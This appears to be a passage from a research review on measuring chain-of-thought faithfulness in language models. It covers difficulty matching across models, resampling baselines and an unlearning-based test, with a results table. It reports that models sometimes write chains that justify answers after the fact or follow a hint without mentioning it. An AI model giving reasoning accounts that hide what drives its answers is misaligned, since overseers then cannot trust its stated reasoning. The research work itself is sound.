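Matching models on accuracy without a chain doesn't control for their accuracy with a chain. If a model never solves a question without a chain, every correct answer it reaches with one counts as a change. If the large model's chains led it to the right answer on 90% of the hardest questions, and it could solve none of them without a chain, at least 90% of its answers would change. It would then seem more reliant on its chains than the small model because its written reasoning is more accurate. The researcher should therefore also report accuracy with a chain on the matched questions.

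Chance can interfere with the matching too. A model that solves a question one time in ten will still fail all 20 attempts about 12% of the time, so some questions will look harder than they are. The edit test should use fresh answers, not the ones used to select the questions. Questions that no model solves may also have wrong answer keys or unclear wording. If two models differ greatly in ability, few questions will be equally hard for both, apart from those that both always solve or both always fail.

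### Setting the difficulty for each model

When few questions match, a researcher can instead give each model questions that are about equally hard for it. Sourav and Balwani (2026) did this with five models in *The Tell-Tale Trace* to study how the text of successful reasoning differs from that of failed reasoning. They did not test faithfulness, but a researcher could set difficulty the same way for an edit test.

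The researchers gave models logical formulas and asked whether any assignment of true and false to the variables would satisfy every clause. They varied the complexity of the formulas and chose levels at which a model was right between 30% and 90% of the time. Qwen3-14B scored above this range at every level they tried, while Llama3-8B and OLMo2-13B fell below it on the harder ones. Llama3-70B stayed within it at four levels. Using a single level for all models would have produced almost no failures for some and almost no successes for others.

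Sourav and Balwani call the range ad hoc, and it would be too wide for comparing agreement scores, because even independent answers agree far more often at 90% accuracy than at 30%. An edit test needs a much narrower range, which should be based on the models' accuracy when they answer without a chain of thought. The addition problems that Lanham and colleagues used would suit this well, because the researcher could give each model sums of the length that it solves half the time without writing out the steps.

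Equal accuracy still doesn't make two sets of questions equivalent. In the range chosen for Llama3-70B, the model was right on 52.6% of satisfiable formulas but only 15.9% of unsatisfiable ones. To show that a formula is unsatisfiable, the model must prove that no assignment works, but it often claimed to have found one that did. Shen and colleagues similarly found unfaithful chains on both easy and hard problems. Models justified their answers after the fact on easy problems, and skipped steps or contradicted themselves on hard ones. Two models tested at different difficulty levels could therefore get different faithfulness scores because of the kind of problem they were given.

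Writing style also differs between model families. Sourav and Balwani compared wrong chains from Llama3-8B with correct ones from Qwen3-14B on the same problems, and found the wrong chains were about half as long and used more of their text to check clauses. Neither difference appeared when the correct chains came from Llama3-70B instead. The wrong chains were more repetitive in both comparisons. Comparing models within one family is therefore safer, even when the problems are the same.

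### Comparing checkpoints

Researchers can use checkpoints to vary training while keeping a model's size and architecture fixed, or to compare models of different sizes at equal loss, as the forum comment proposed. Comparing models at equal loss separates size from average ability better than comparing finished models does. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so two models with the same loss may differ greatly at algebra. The larger model will also have seen less training text when it reaches the smaller one's loss, and an early checkpoint may not follow instructions well enough to take the test.

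Comparing checkpoints of a single model does not by itself separate honesty from ability, because ability usually improves as training continues. Xin made a simple comparison of this kind between Qwen3 models before and after their further training, and found almost no difference in reliance at 4 billion parameters and above. A researcher would still need to match the checkpoints on questions that are equally hard for both.

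### Counting the changes that occur without an edit

None of these designs removes the effect of random sampling. A resampling baseline measures that effect by counting how often the answer changes when the model continues from an unaltered chain. For the agreement score, the model writes a second complete chain instead.

A model's answers can change even when no mistake is inserted in its chain, so the raw rate of change can be misleading. If 30% of one model's answers and 22% of another's change when mistakes are inserted, but 20% and 4% change without them, the mistakes add 10 points for the first model and 18 for the second. The second model then seems to rely more on its chain, despite its lower raw rate. Subtracting the baseline is only a rough correction, because an answer that would have changed anyway cannot also show the effect of the mistake. It also doesn't control for ability,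 since a model that is certain of an answer without its chain will rarely change it in either condition.

Sourav and Balwani included a related control when they tried to correct wrong answers from Llama3-70B. They used one prompt with instructions to split the problem into cases and look for contradictions, and another with only a request for a second careful attempt. The second prompt let them distinguish any benefit of the advice from any benefit of trying again.

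### Removing a step from the model's weights

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) remove a step's content from the model's weights, without changing the prompt, to stop the model from restoring the step. Bentham and colleagues had proposed a similar test but had not run it.

The model answers a question with and without a chain of thought, and the researchers keep the question only if the two answers agree. They then split the chain into sentences. For each sentence, they retrain a separate copy of the model to make that sentence's content less probable. The training targets only words that carry content, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, and changes only a part of the network thought to store facts. A penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions on sentences from other chains. Each altered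 copy then answers the question without a chain. If any copy's answer changes, the researchers call the whole chain faithful.

The experiment covered four models and up to 250 questions from each of four datasets. The table shows the share of chains counted as faithful under unlearning, then the share under the mistakes test on the same questions.

| Model | ARC Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
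|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40% / 16% | 44% / 18% | 29% / 30% | 31% / 32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% / 31% | 69% / 46% | 65% / 65% | 71% / 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% / 32% | 60% / 36% | 45% / 37% | 48% / 30% |
| Phi-3 mini | 39% / 28% | 46% / 38% | 54% / 52% | 22% / 50% |

Unlearning usually gave a higher faithfulness figure than the mistakes test, and Tutek and colleagues infer that edits to the text may underestimate faithfulness. That inference is uncertain because unlearning gets one chance per sentence to change the answer, while the mistakes test, as they describe it, alters only one sentence. If each unlearning attempt changed the answer by accident 5% of the time, a five-sentence chain would count as faithful 23% of the time and a ten-sentence chain 40% of the time.

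The researchers checked for accidental damage. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, and on 20 other questions from the same dataset, the altered models kept between 94.8% and 99.5% of their answers. These side effects are small for one sentence but can add up over a chain. For Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, 4.3% of the other answers changed. Over five sentences, changes at that rate would make about 20% of chains count as faithful, compared with the 31% observed. In most other cases, side effects would account for a much smaller share of the result by the same calculation.

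The scores may also depend on ability. The smaller Llama model scored higher than the larger one on every dataset under both tests, which is consistent with Lanham and colleagues' results above 13 billion parameters. Side effects do not explain the gap on StrategyQA, where the smaller model kept more of its other answers. Stronger unlearning doesn't explain the gap either, since the procedure reduced the probability of the sentences less in the smaller model on three of the four datasets. The smaller model may have been less certain of its answers, so a similar disturbance changed them more easily. The two models also come from different releases, so size may not be the only relevant difference.

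The rule that a model's answers with and without the chain must agree limits the comparison further. It excludes questions on which the chain changed the answer, which are often the ones where the model needed the chain most. It also leaves each model with a different set of questions. The published percentages for ARC Challenge imply 192 chains for the larger Llama model and 177 for the smaller one. To compare models fairly, researchers would have to use questions that remain for both models and on which both models are about equally certain.

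Tutek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.935 between how thoroughly they unlearned a step and how often the answer changed, and took this to suggest that the chains are generally faithful. But more thorough unlearning could change more answers simply by damaging the model more. The chains that models wrote after unlearning are better evidence. When the altered model gave the same new answer with and without a chain, another language model judged that the new chain supported a different answer than the old chain did in 67% to 94% of cases. The unlearning had therefore changed what the model wrote as well as which option it chose.

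An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may have another valid way to reach the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness. If larger models have more of these alternative ways, the score will underestimate their faithfulness by more.

Zaman and Srivastava applied unlearning to chains that followed a hint without mentioning it. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could test counted as faithful on every task and with every type of hint, and results for Llama 3 8B were similar in most cases. But when they replaced the text of such chains with an ellipsis, Llama 3 8B changed its answer less than 20% of the time with the professor and metadata hints. Part of the discrepancy arises because unlearning covers only questions on which the model also gives the hinted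 answer without a chain, where removing the text is least likely to change the answer.
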